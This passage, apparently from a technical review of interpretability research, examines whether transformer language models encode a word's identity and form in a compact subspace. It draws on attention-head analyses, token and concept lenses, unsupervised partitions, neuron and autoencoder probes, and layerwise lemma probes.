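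The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix with singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a matrix as a sum of components that each read one direction and write one direction. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 components. In one inhibition head, the score for one component's connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. The head that detects repeated names used two components far more than the others. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced the inhibition by 7–14%.

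These channels carry a word's place in a sequence, such as third in a list, rather than the word itself. When Merullo and colleagues moved an inhibition head's output along its one direction, the mover head avoided the first name at one end of the line and the second name at the other, regardless of which names they were. Three such components span a 3-dimensional space, which the researchers explored using shopping lists. Each prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Different regions of the space made the mover head attend to the first object, the second, and so on. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may be why GPT-2 Small does badly on long lists. Moving the vector into the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%.

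Merullo and colleagues' most relevant result for word identity is negative. They also examined the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, which must carry the earlier token's identity, and found that none of the 64 components stood out. One plausible explanation is that a choice between two names needs only one direction, while a choice among the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary needs many, so this link may use most of the 64 dimensions. But they tested only one pair of heads of this type, and other pairs may differ.

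In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the method to directions within single components. They applied SVD to the weights of both heads and MLPs, then trained a mask that assigns each direction a number between 0 and 1. The training keeps the model's predictions close to the originals, while a penalty pushes as many of the numbers as possible towards zero. They report that a small subset of directions is enough for the task with "John" and "Mary", and that a single head can combine several functions in separate directions. Some directions consistently favour "he" or "she" as the next word, and changing the strength of one of them controls the prediction. This supports the existence of compact channels for particular choices, but choosing between two pronouns requires much less information than identifying any word in the vocabulary.

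### Finding the heads that copy tokens

The channels in GPT-2 came from a circuit for one kind of sentence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by a team at Northeastern University, introduced a more general procedure that scores every head in a model by how much it contributes to copying. The prompt consists of a string of random tokens, then a target, then the same random string again. A model that copies well will predict the target next. In a corrupted version, the team replaces everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that the model has nothing to copy. They then take one head's output from the original run, insert it at the same position in the corrupted run, and measure how much more likely the target becomes:

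copying score = average of [*P*(target, with the head's output inserted) − *P*(target, without it)]

The target is a random token for token-copying heads and a later piece of a longer word or name for heads that copy meanings, which the team calls concept induction heads. For example, Llama's tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The team inserts the head's output at the position before "w" but measures the probability of "ax", the token after "w". A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" and have little effect on "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word.

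A head might also carry several tokens at once without treating them as a word. The team therefore repeated the test with random token sequences in place of names. Some heads made the second random token more likely, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third as large as with names.

The two scores did not correlate, and the heads ranked highest on one had little overlap with those ranked highest on the other. The two groups of heads also attend to different places. When the model is about to copy a word, token-copying heads attend most to its first token, while concept heads attend most to its last. In Llama-2-7b, the token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the end of the name. The separation isn't complete, since the head with the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b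 also attends noticeably to the ends of words.

Concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. A head can copy a token only if the residual stream at the position it reads from still encodes that token's identity, so the late token-copying heads are indirect evidence that this information persists into late layers, at least at some positions.

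### The token lens and the concept lens

If a head mostly copies tokens, its *OV* matrix should pick out the part of a vector that identifies the token. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, from the same team, adds up these matrices for the 80 heads of Llama-2-7b with the highest token-copying scores:

token lens = *O*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + *O*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub> + … + *O*<sub>80</sub>*V*<sub>80</sub>

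The concept lens is the same sum over the top 80 concept heads. Multiplying a vector from the residual stream by one of these matrices gives a new vector with the same number of dimensions.

The number 80 comes from an earlier experiment on translation. The team took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word, and this worked best with about 80 heads. This result supports using 80 concept heads, but it is weak evidence for how many token-copying heads to use.

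Adding heads from different layers also assumes that every layer uses the same directions. If all 80 heads were in one layer, the lens would give exactly what they would jointly add to the stream if each put its full attention weight on that position. But they come from many layers, and each normally receives the vector from its own layer, whereas the lens applies all of them to a vector from a single layer. The team cites earlier work in which such sums were effective, and suggests that this may be because representations in the middle layers are largely interchangeable.

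To test the lenses, the team used the arithmetic that made the older word2vec embeddings famous, in which "king" − "man" + "woman" gives roughly "queen". The equivalent test for spelling is "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". An invented example with three numbers shows how a lens can help. The first number identifies the verb, the second the ending, and the third stands for everything else in the vector:

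| Word | Vector | With only the first two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "code" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "coding" | (1, 3, 5) | (1, 3) |
| "dance" | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0) |
| "dancing" | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3) |

With the full vectors, the sum is (1, 3, 5) − (1, 0, 0) + (4, 0, 1) = (4, 3, 6). The nearest word is "coding", because the third number dominates. With only the first two numbers, the sum is (4, 3), which exactly matches "dancing".

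The actual test runs each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "Here is a random word in English:", and takes the vector at the word's last token. It then multiplies the vectors by the lens, does the arithmetic, and checks whether the right word is the nearest neighbour among all the words in that task. To succeed on "dancing", the lens has to preserve both the verb and its ending, so the test measures word form rather than lemma.

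### What the lenses can and can't do

On capital cities ("Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing"), the concept lens reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. Llama-2-7b itself did about as well as the concept lens when given five worked examples and asked for the capital in words. The concept lens also did better than the raw vectors on other tasks that depend on meaning, such as getting from "uncle" to "aunt".

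The token lens did best on changes of spelling, such as "search" to "searches". Both lenses worked on noun plurals, which makes sense because "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Only the token lens worked on the plural endings of verbs, which mostly reflect agreement with the subject.

As a control for the choice of heads, the team also tried the sum over all the heads in the model. The selected heads did better than this sum on most of the 14 tasks from the original word2vec paper. The exceptions were adverbs ("amazing", "amazingly"), comparatives ("big", "bigger") and superlatives ("great", "greatest"). All three are changes of spelling, where the token-copying heads should have an advantage. For these tasks, the improvement over raw vectors may come from using attention weights in general.

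Other failures come more from the arithmetic than from the lens. For opposites, "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" − "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. The arithmetic also poorly fits tasks that map many words to one answer, such as finding a word's first letter. The paper cites first letters as a success for the token heads in its introduction, but uses them in its appendix to explain why many tasks failed. Both can be true if the lens improved on a low baseline.

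The arithmetic was less accurate for present participles than for capital cities, which is harder to explain because participles seem simpler. The wrong answer was often one of the three words in the original expression. Tokenization may contribute to the errors. If the tokenizer splits a participle, its last token could be little more than the ending, and the vector at that token would identify the verb only if earlier layers had moved that information from the preceding token.

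The tasks are also small, which limits what the successes show. The correct word only has to be nearer than the other words in the same task, rather than every other word in the vocabulary. One currency task, for example, covers only 30 countries. A lens could do well on such tasks while losing distinctions between thousands of other words.

### Full rank, but 256 dimensions are enough

Neither lens is strictly a projection onto a subspace. Each head of Llama-2-7b has 128 dimensions, so 80 heads have up to 10,240 in total, more than the 4,096 of the residual stream. The team confirmed that both sums have full rank, so inverting either one would in principle recover the original vector exactly. The lenses can still improve the arithmetic because they stretch some directions and shrink others, so the nearest neighbour depends mainly on the stretched ones.

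To find out how many directions the arithmetic needs, the team used SVD to rank the directions by how strongly each lens amplifies them, kept the strongest *r*, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up at *r* = 256, which is 6% of the 4,096 dimensions and equal to the width of two heads. In effect, the lenses project the vectors onto a much smaller subspace.

The sum over all heads also kept its accuracy at 256 dimensions, which weakens the result as evidence for a compact token subspace. Low effective rank is therefore not specific to heads that copy tokens, and it may partly reflect how little information these small tasks require. The team also chose the best layer for each task before reducing the rank.

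Nor did the team test the other 3,840 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting the strongest 256 would remove the word's identity.

### Dividing the residual stream without labels

The lenses depend on choosing the right heads. The label-free search in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by two researchers at Saarland University, avoids this choice. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), learns a rotation of the stream and then cuts the rotated vector into consecutive parts, each of which is a subspace. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise

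the average over all vectors of Σ<sub>*s*</sub> distance(part *s* of the vector, part *s* of its nearest neighbour)

where the method finds the nearest neighbour separately for each part.

This objective is based on the idea that a property such as the current token can have only one value at a time. Suppose there were 100 possible tokens and 100 possible positions. A subspace that held only the token would have about 100 clusters of vectors, so nearly every vector would have a close neighbour. A subspace that mixed the token with the position would have 10,000 combinations, so close neighbours would be much rarer. Minimising the distances therefore favours subspaces that each hold one property.

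The method also determines the size of each subspace. It begins with blocks of 32 dimensions and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how strongly two blocks depend on each other. If the mutual information between two blocks is too high for their size, the method merges them and continues training. Every subspace therefore has a multiple of 32 dimensions, and the method can't find a subspace with fewer than 32.

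The researchers first tried NDM on a small artificial network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network placed the two groups at right angles to each other, and NDM recovered the division. They then applied it to GPT-2 Small. After the fifth of the model's 12 layers, it divided the 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces. They then searched about 1.2 million vectors for close matches within each subspace:

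| Subspaces | Dimensions | What the matching texts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 | The latest one or two tokens, in most cases |
| One | 64 | A repeated token if it was fairly rare, otherwise the current token |
| One | 64 | The previous token, almost without the current one |
| One | 32 | The position in the text |
| One | 32 | The topic |
| Two | 32 each | Nothing clear |

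One of the five subspaces for recent tokens, with 96 dimensions, responded mostly to the exact current token, making it the closest the method comes to a subspace for word identity. In one of the two largest subspaces, the vectors at "for" and "a" in the phrase "for a while" matched other occurrences of those tokens, but the vector at "while" matched texts containing the whole phrase. The researchers describe this subspace as following the "current semantic unit" rather than the token, and suggest that the model has a kind of "internal tokenization". The concept heads in Llama-2-7b fit this description, since they copy whole words from their last token.

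The table gives mixed support to the idea of a compact subspace. A subspace of 96 dimensions, an eighth of the stream, is enough to group texts by their exact token. But the five subspaces that mostly track recent tokens total 512 dimensions, two thirds of the stream, so deleting only the 96-dimensional one would probably not remove the token's identity.

### How well the partition matches known circuits

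The descriptions in the table depend on people reading examples, so the researchers also ran five tests based on known circuits. In each, they changed one fact in the prompt, such as the order of two names, and replaced one subspace at a time with its value from the changed prompt. If a single subspace holds the fact, replacing it should produce nearly all of the effect on the model's prediction. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has the whole effect. NDM scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder features, at most 0.38 for subspaces from PCA, and 0.21 for random ones.

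The score of 0.71 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests that produced the score. The other settings scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The score also depends on the training text, and comparable settings scored about 0.6 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data.

The clearest result concerns the previous token, which is the information an induction head needs. Replacing the 64-dimensional subspace for the previous token changed the model's preference between the two names by 3.60, while no other subspace changed it by more than 0.03. This was also the only test unaffected by the change of training text. The result may explain why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component between the previous-token head and the induction head. The previous token seems to occupy a limited subspace, but one about as wide as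 a whole head rather than one or two dimensions wide. The tests used only names, and their blocks of 32 dimensions were too coarse to show whether a narrower subspace would be enough.

None of the five tests replaced the current token, so the only evidence for its subspaces is the matching texts. This is weaker than the evidence for the previous token's subspaces.

### Different assumptions, and no direct comparison

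All of these methods can produce a compact subspace, but they make different assumptions about what one would look like:

| Method | Starting point | Main assumption | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank channels | Weights of two connected heads | A few components dominate the connection | Residual stream, GPT-2 Small |
| Token lens | Weights of 80 token-copying heads | Different layers use the same directions | Residual stream, Llama-2-7b |
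| Unsupervised partition | Activations on ordinary text | Properties lie at right angles, in blocks of at least 32 dimensions | Residual stream, GPT-2 Small |
| LIS | Differences between synonyms | Subtracting a synonym cancels the meaning | MLP activations, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B |

If the token lens, the partition and the LIS identified the same directions, together they would be much stronger evidence for a single subspace than any one of them is alone. The papers that introduced them don't measure this overlap, and it can't be calculated from their published results, because those results concern different models or different spaces.

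GPT-2 Small would be a natural place to compare the methods. One could score its 144 heads for token copying, build a token lens, and check whether the directions the lens amplifies most lie in the 96-dimensional subspace for the current token. To include the LIS, one would first multiply its directions by the MLP's output matrix *W*<sub>out</sub> to map them into the residual stream. If the stream contains several copies of the token's identity, as the partition suggests, each method could have found a different one, so a low overlap wouldn't necessarily mean that any method had failed.

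## The case that word form is spread across the network

The synonym comparison, the token-copying heads and the label-free search all suggest that word form needs only a limited number of directions. But Ait Hou and Hwa also report an experiment that seems to show the opposite. They sorted GPT-2's MLP neurons by how well each one separates a word's senses, then trained linear probes on one group of neurons at a time:

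| Group of neurons | Accuracy for sense | Accuracy for word form |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91% | about 85% |
| Sense-blind | 42% | about 85% |
| Random | 69% | about 85% |

The groups of neurons differ greatly in how well a probe can detect sense from them, but hardly at all in how well it can detect word form. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that word identity is distributed, because a probe can detect the word from very different groups. This contradicts their finding of a 20-dimensional subspace only if a code spread over many neurons must also be spread over many directions.

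### Sense-selective neurons, sense-blind neurons and form detectors

Ait Hou and Hwa sort the neurons with a sense selectivity index, which they calculate separately for each word:

index = |average activation for sense A − average activation for sense B| / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much a neuron's activation varies among sentences that use the word in the same sense. If a neuron's activation averages 3 when "bank" means a lender and 1 when it means a riverside, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.8, its index for "bank" is 2.5. A neuron is sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. In each layer of GPT-2, 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons, less than 1%, are sense-selective.

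A sense-blind neuron might respond to any noun rather than to a particular word, so Ait Hou and Hwa identify form detectors separately, without using sense labels. For each word, they multiply each neuron's consistency score by its specificity score. Consistency is high if the neuron's activation varies little, relative to its average, across all the word's sentences. Specificity is high if the neuron responds differently to this word than to others. The neurons with the highest products are the word's form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors have an index below 0.5, and only 0.1% have an index above 2.

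This overlap is only partly independent confirmation that neurons for word form ignore sense, although Ait Hou and Hwa present it as independent, because neurons that separate the senses get worse consistency scores. If a neuron's averages for two equally common senses are two standard deviations apart, its activations across all the sentences have a standard deviation about 41% larger than if the averages were equal. The 67.3% also needs a baseline, because with ten sentences per sense and normally distributed activations, a neuron with no preference between senses would score below 0.5 about 72% of the time. The form detectors therefore show about as little preference between senses as a sample this small could reveal, but ordinary neurons might score similarly, and Ait Hou and Hwa don't report the share of all neurons that score below 0.5.

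They also use the form detectors to correct a standard score for how many unrelated concepts a neuron mixes. The correction reclassifies 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider these figures lower bounds because the correction uses only the top 50 form detectors for each word.

### How much the probes on neuron groups show

Ait Hou and Hwa test their logistic regression probes on one held-out sentence at a time. The 42% for sense-blind neurons is below the 50% expected by chance with two equally common senses, probably because removing one sentence from a balanced set leaves its sense in the minority, and a probe with no useful information tends to predict the majority sense. The sense-blind group therefore seems to hold almost no usable information about sense.

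The 91% accuracy for sense-selective neurons may be too high. If Ait Hou and Hwa chose the neuron groups using the same sentences they used to test the probes, some neurons would qualify by chance. For a word with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the dataset, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would have an index above 2. The accuracy for word form is less likely to be inflated this way, because the index compares senses of a single word, not different words.

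The 85% is hard to interpret on its own because Ait Hou and Hwa don't report a chance level. If each probe distinguished examples of one word from an equal number of other examples, guessing would score 50%. If it had to choose among all 407 words, guessing would score about 0.25%, and 85% would mean that a probe can identify words very precisely from each group.

Sense may also be less concentrated than the table suggests. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous nouns from Wikipedia, Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense from GPT-2's neurons. Accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% with all neurons, and 83.6% with sense-blind neurons. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing the more common sense, but the gap of about six percentage points between selective and sense-blind neurons is far smaller than the gap between 91% and 42%, possibly because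 the groups were larger. A classifier can perform well by combining many weak signals, for sense as well as for word form.

### What autoencoder features add

Because single neurons can mix unrelated concepts, many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions called features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

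Here *b* is a fixed vector, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for this input. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The list of features, or dictionary, has many more entries than the vector being approximated. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, and the two senses of "bank" activate different features.

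Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with published autoencoders for the residual stream, so the results concern a different space from the neuron probes. They count a feature as active for a word if it fires in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. It is sense-blind if it fires for both senses and its average strengths differ by less than half a standard deviation. For GPT-2, they compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features:

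| Layer (counting from 0) | Active features per word, 32k | Sense-blind, 32k | Active features per word, 128k | Sense-blind, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

With the larger dictionary, the sense-blind share was higher at four of the five layers. In Pythia-410M it ranged from 19% to 36%, and the overall range was 18–36%.

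Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found that dictionary size does matter up to a point. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and checked whether the strongest feature at the word was the same in both sentences. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest feature favoured next tokens such as "flight" and "gravity" when "space" meant outer space, and "occupied" and "vacated" when it meant a gap between teeth. Larger dictionaries did better until they reached about 64 times the width of the vector. The dictionaries that Ait Hou and Hwa compared are about 43 and 171 times the width of GPT-2's residual stream, so most of the increase is above the size at which Minegishi and colleagues stopped seeing improvement.

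Minegishi and colleagues also report that features separate senses better from about the sixth layer onwards, and in attention outputs more than in MLP outputs. They measure this with specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs whose strongest features differ. They point out that an autoencoder whose features fire at random would score nearly perfectly. For attention outputs, the strongest feature also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same, so instability may explain part of the apparent advantage.

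A sense-blind feature is compatible with either view of word identity. If the model represents the word "bank" along its own direction, a good autoencoder should contain a feature that fires for both senses. But a feature for nouns would also be sense-blind, and it gives little information about which noun is present. The 18–36% is therefore the share of features that don't separate senses, and an upper limit on the share that encode word form.

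Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132, from layer 8 of GPT-2, which is sense-blind for 232 of their words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, although its automatically generated label describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form.

But a feature that responds in the same way to 232 words can't identify any one of them. Its on/off state provides at most one bit of information, while distinguishing 407 equally likely words takes almost nine. It could still contribute to a combined code, as one binary digit contributes to a number, if it were reliably on for some words and off for others. A feature can be sense-blind without meeting this condition. By a rough estimate, one that fired at random on 47.5% of inputs would pass the test for about half of the words, compared with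 the 57% (232 of 407) observed. To show that the feature encodes word form, one would need to compare how much it varies between words with how much it varies among sentences that contain the same word.

Autoencoders can also make a property look more dispersed than it is in the model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B represents a token's first letter. A linear probe on the residual stream detected first letters better than the best-matching feature in any autoencoder they compared. In one autoencoder, a feature fired for most tokens that begin with "s" but not for "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much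 along the probe's direction. When the researchers removed that contribution from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

They call this absorption and attribute it to the penalty on active features. The word "short" always begins with "s", so the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by including the letter information in the feature for the word. The model may therefore have a single direction for "starts with S" while the autoencoder divides it among dozens of features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to compare autoencoder designs. It counts absorption as complete when all of a letter's main features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe direction.

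### Letters in the token embeddings

The first-letter experiments are based on the view that word form is a collection of properties rather than a single label. These properties include spelling, length, capitalization, prefixes and suffixes, and pronunciation. If a model represents them separately, it could use many directions for word form even if each property needs only a few.

The tokenizer replaces "cats" with an arbitrary number, so a model might not learn which letters the word contains. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone and tested it on 1,000 unseen tokens. It spelled 31.8% correctly from RoBERTa-Large's embeddings and 32.9% from GPT-2-Medium's. When they removed similar tokens from the training set, so that the network could not use "dog" to spell "dogs", the scores fell to about 18%. With random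 vectors in place of embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

Spelling out a token is a demanding test because one wrong letter counts as a failure. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked only whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate nonlinear classifier for each letter on equal numbers of tokens with and without it, and kept related forms such as "walk" and "walked" together in either the training set or the test set. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 93.7 for GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), 84.3 for GPT-2, 67.6 for GloVe (an older set of fixed word vectors), and 48.4 for random vectors.

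Part of this knowledge probably comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can often predict that a word contains the letter. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a classifier on grammatical features alone, which did much better than the random control but did not account for all of GPT-J's performance. They suggest that inconsistent tokenization also helps by exposing the model to related strings divided in different ways. If grammar does contribute, a letter probe may succeed partly by using directions for grammar, and its success would not prove that the letter has its own direction.

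Results from newer studies are more mixed. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on lowercase tokens of at least five letters. Nonlinear probes identified the first letter from the embeddings with more than 80% accuracy in three of the models, but accuracy declined steadily for later letters. Even the first letter was hard to recover in the fourth model, Amber. Yet the models could spell much better than these probe results suggest. LLaMA3-8B correctly spelled 94.4% of its tokens when given a few examples.

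Hiraoka and Inui then probed every layer and found that accuracy rises sharply partway through the network, at a relative depth of about 0.45 in LLaMA3-8B. They call this a "breakthrough" at which the model reconstructs its knowledge of characters. These probes use the vector just before the letter to be written, rather than the vector at the original token. In the final layers, the same vector determines the model's next output, so high accuracy there mostly reflects the letter about to be written and doesn't show that the word's own vector contains its full spelling.

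Ordinary training may leave out some spelling knowledge. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent improvements across model sizes from adding character information, even on benchmarks with no obvious connection to spelling. Itzhak and Levy, however, added spelling to a model's embeddings before training and saw almost no lasting benefit.

Models can also rebuild a word's identity from its letters in later layers, even when no single input vector contained it. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes models that receive text as single characters. Comparing their hidden states with the input embedding matrix recovers between 51.1% and 96.8% of the original word tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

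### Whether these properties have their own directions

A nonlinear probe can show that information is present but doesn't identify a direction for it. In *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, MW and JB replaced Kaushal and Mahowald's classifiers with linear ones and got similar scores. They also trained 26 linear probes for first letters. Choosing the letter whose probe direction had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding gave the right answer for 98.7% of tokens, slightly better than GPT-J's 96.7% when prompted for the letter. They calculated the probes' F1 scores over the whole vocabulary, which presumably includes the tokens used for training, so both those scores and the 98.7% may be somewhat optimistic.

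They then tested whether deleting a direction makes GPT-J forget the letter. For a token with embedding *x* and a first-letter direction *u* of length one, they gave the model

*x* − *k*(*x*·*u*)*u*

At *k* = 1 this is an ordinary projection. GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5% of tokens.

This result seems to show that the letter is stored redundantly, but elimination may explain much of it. Most embeddings have a positive similarity with only one of the 26 directions. The projection reduces that similarity to zero, which is still higher than the other 25 values, so choosing the closest direction still gave the right letter in 74.4% of cases. Deleting all 26 directions together would have been a better test.

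The results at *k* = 2, which reverses the component instead of deleting it, are better evidence of redundancy. The closest direction was wrong for 97.5% of tokens, but GPT-J was wrong for only 25.2%. For " contact", it still answered "C" at *k* = 29. The model must have used either something besides the similarities with these 26 directions or directions that differ slightly from the ones the probes found.

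The directions do specifically affect which letter GPT-J names, though. When it changed its answer for " hatred" from "h" to "a" at *k* = 2, it defined the word correctly, and it still did at *k* = 10. Adding the direction of a randomly chosen letter made GPT-J name that letter in 94% of 300 trials, or 98% after adjusting for differences in probe vector length. Larger additions made the definitions worse, but pushing an embedding far enough in any random direction did too, so this doesn't show that letters and meaning share directions.

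Hiraoka and Inui found the opposite, as their linear probes failed to extract letters from their models' embeddings. The models, tokens and test procedures all differ, so the source of the disagreement is unclear. Chanin and colleagues' linear probes worked on tokens held out from training, but they used the residual stream of another model.

The evidence is clearer for sound. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to predict, from a word's embedding in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which of 44 English phonemes the word contains. The probe was correct for about 96% of single-token words. It also scored 42% on random embeddings, which contain no information about sound, so part of the 96% probably reflects memorisation or a lenient score. For stronger evidence, they started from "leet", subtracted the direction for its vowel and added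 the direction for the vowel in "let". As they made this change larger, the model's suggested rhymes tended to switch to the new vowel.

| Property | Vectors | Evidence for a direction |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | GPT-J embeddings | 26 linear probes; adding a direction changes the letter the model names |
| First letter | Gemma-2-2B residual stream | 26 linear probes; removing one component cancels a feature's effect |
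| Later letters | Embeddings of four 7B models | Nonlinear probes only, with declining accuracy |
| Phonemes | Llama-3.2-1B embeddings | 44 linear directions; swapping vowels changes rhymes |
| Length, capitals, leading space, endings | GPT-J embeddings | Linear probes with "varying degrees of success" |

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* also provides evidence for the endings "-ing" and "-s", since arithmetic on spelling works after the token lens is applied. None of these properties identifies a word on its own. "Listen" and "silent" have the same letters and the same length, and many words share a first letter or a vowel. Together, though, such properties could distinguish most words, and a probe for the word could use whichever ones are present in the neurons available to it.

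### How the same paper can report both

Supporters of a compact subspace respond to the neuron-group probes by pointing out that directions usually mix many neurons, so a code can be spread over all the neurons and still have very few dimensions. Suppose a layer had four neurons and a single direction for word identity, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If "bank" has a value of 4 along this direction and "lender" has −4, every neuron has a value of 2 for "bank" and −2 for "lender". A probe can tell the words apart from any neuron or group of neurons, but projecting out that one direction sets all four neurons to zero for both words.

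Twenty directions that each mix most of GPT-2's 3,072 MLP neurons would also leave traces of the word in almost any group of neurons. The probe results are therefore good evidence against a small set of neurons dedicated to word form, but weak evidence of how many directions encode it. This argument is less convincing if the groups hold different traces of the word, such as its first letter in one group and its ending in another. Those traces would need separate directions, and deleting the directions that matter for one group might leave the word readable from the rest.

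The LIS and the probes also measure different things. PCA favors directions along which many words differ strongly from their synonyms. A small trace specific to "bank" appears in only one of the 62 differences, so it contributes little to the leading components. A probe for "bank" can still weight that trace heavily if it is consistent.

Deleting the LIS and then retraining the probes on each of the three groups of neurons would distinguish these possibilities. If the probes had relied on the same few directions in every group, their accuracy for word form should fall close to chance in all three. If accuracy stayed near 85%, word form would also have to be encoded outside the subspace. Ait Hou and Hwa report the deletion and the probes only as separate experiments.

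## The case that word identity fades as the layers build meaning

Many researchers expect a transformer to start from the written word and gradually replace it with meaning and with predictions about what comes next, so later layers may encode the word less clearly. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio *R*<sub>lex</sub> is consistent with this, since it is lower in the last layer than in the first in most of their models. The broadest test is Li and Subramani's study of 25 models, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026.

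### Lemma and inflection, layer by layer

Li and Subramani used annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. In every layer, they probed the residual stream at a target word for its lemma and, separately, for its inflection. The English data contain 7,848 lemmas but only eight inflections, such as plural and past tense.

Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

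*W* = (*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>*Y*

Each row of *X* is the vector of one training word, and the matching row of *Y* has a 1 in the column for the correct lemma and 0 elsewhere. The constant *λ*, here 0.01, keeps the weights small. For a new vector *x*, the probe computes *xW* and predicts the lemma with the highest score. The nonlinear probe is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

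The linear probes identified the inflection with about 90% accuracy or better in every English model, at all five depths that Li and Subramani list. Their accuracy for lemmas started between 0.83 and 0.98 and ended between 0.31 and 0.79:

| Model (English lemmas) | Start | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
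| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

The decline is steep in the older and smaller models and modest in the larger ones. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B still picks the right lemma from thousands of candidates three-quarters of the time.

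Li and Subramani report the steepest decline for encoder-only models (bidirectional models such as BERT and DeBERTa), but the width of the vectors may matter as much as the type of model. BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small both have 768 dimensions and score almost the same at every depth. The vectors of Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, which gives a linear probe more room to separate thousands of lemmas. Width isn't the whole explanation, because DeBERTa-v3-Large and BERT-Large are equally wide but end at 0.309 and 0.531, respectively.

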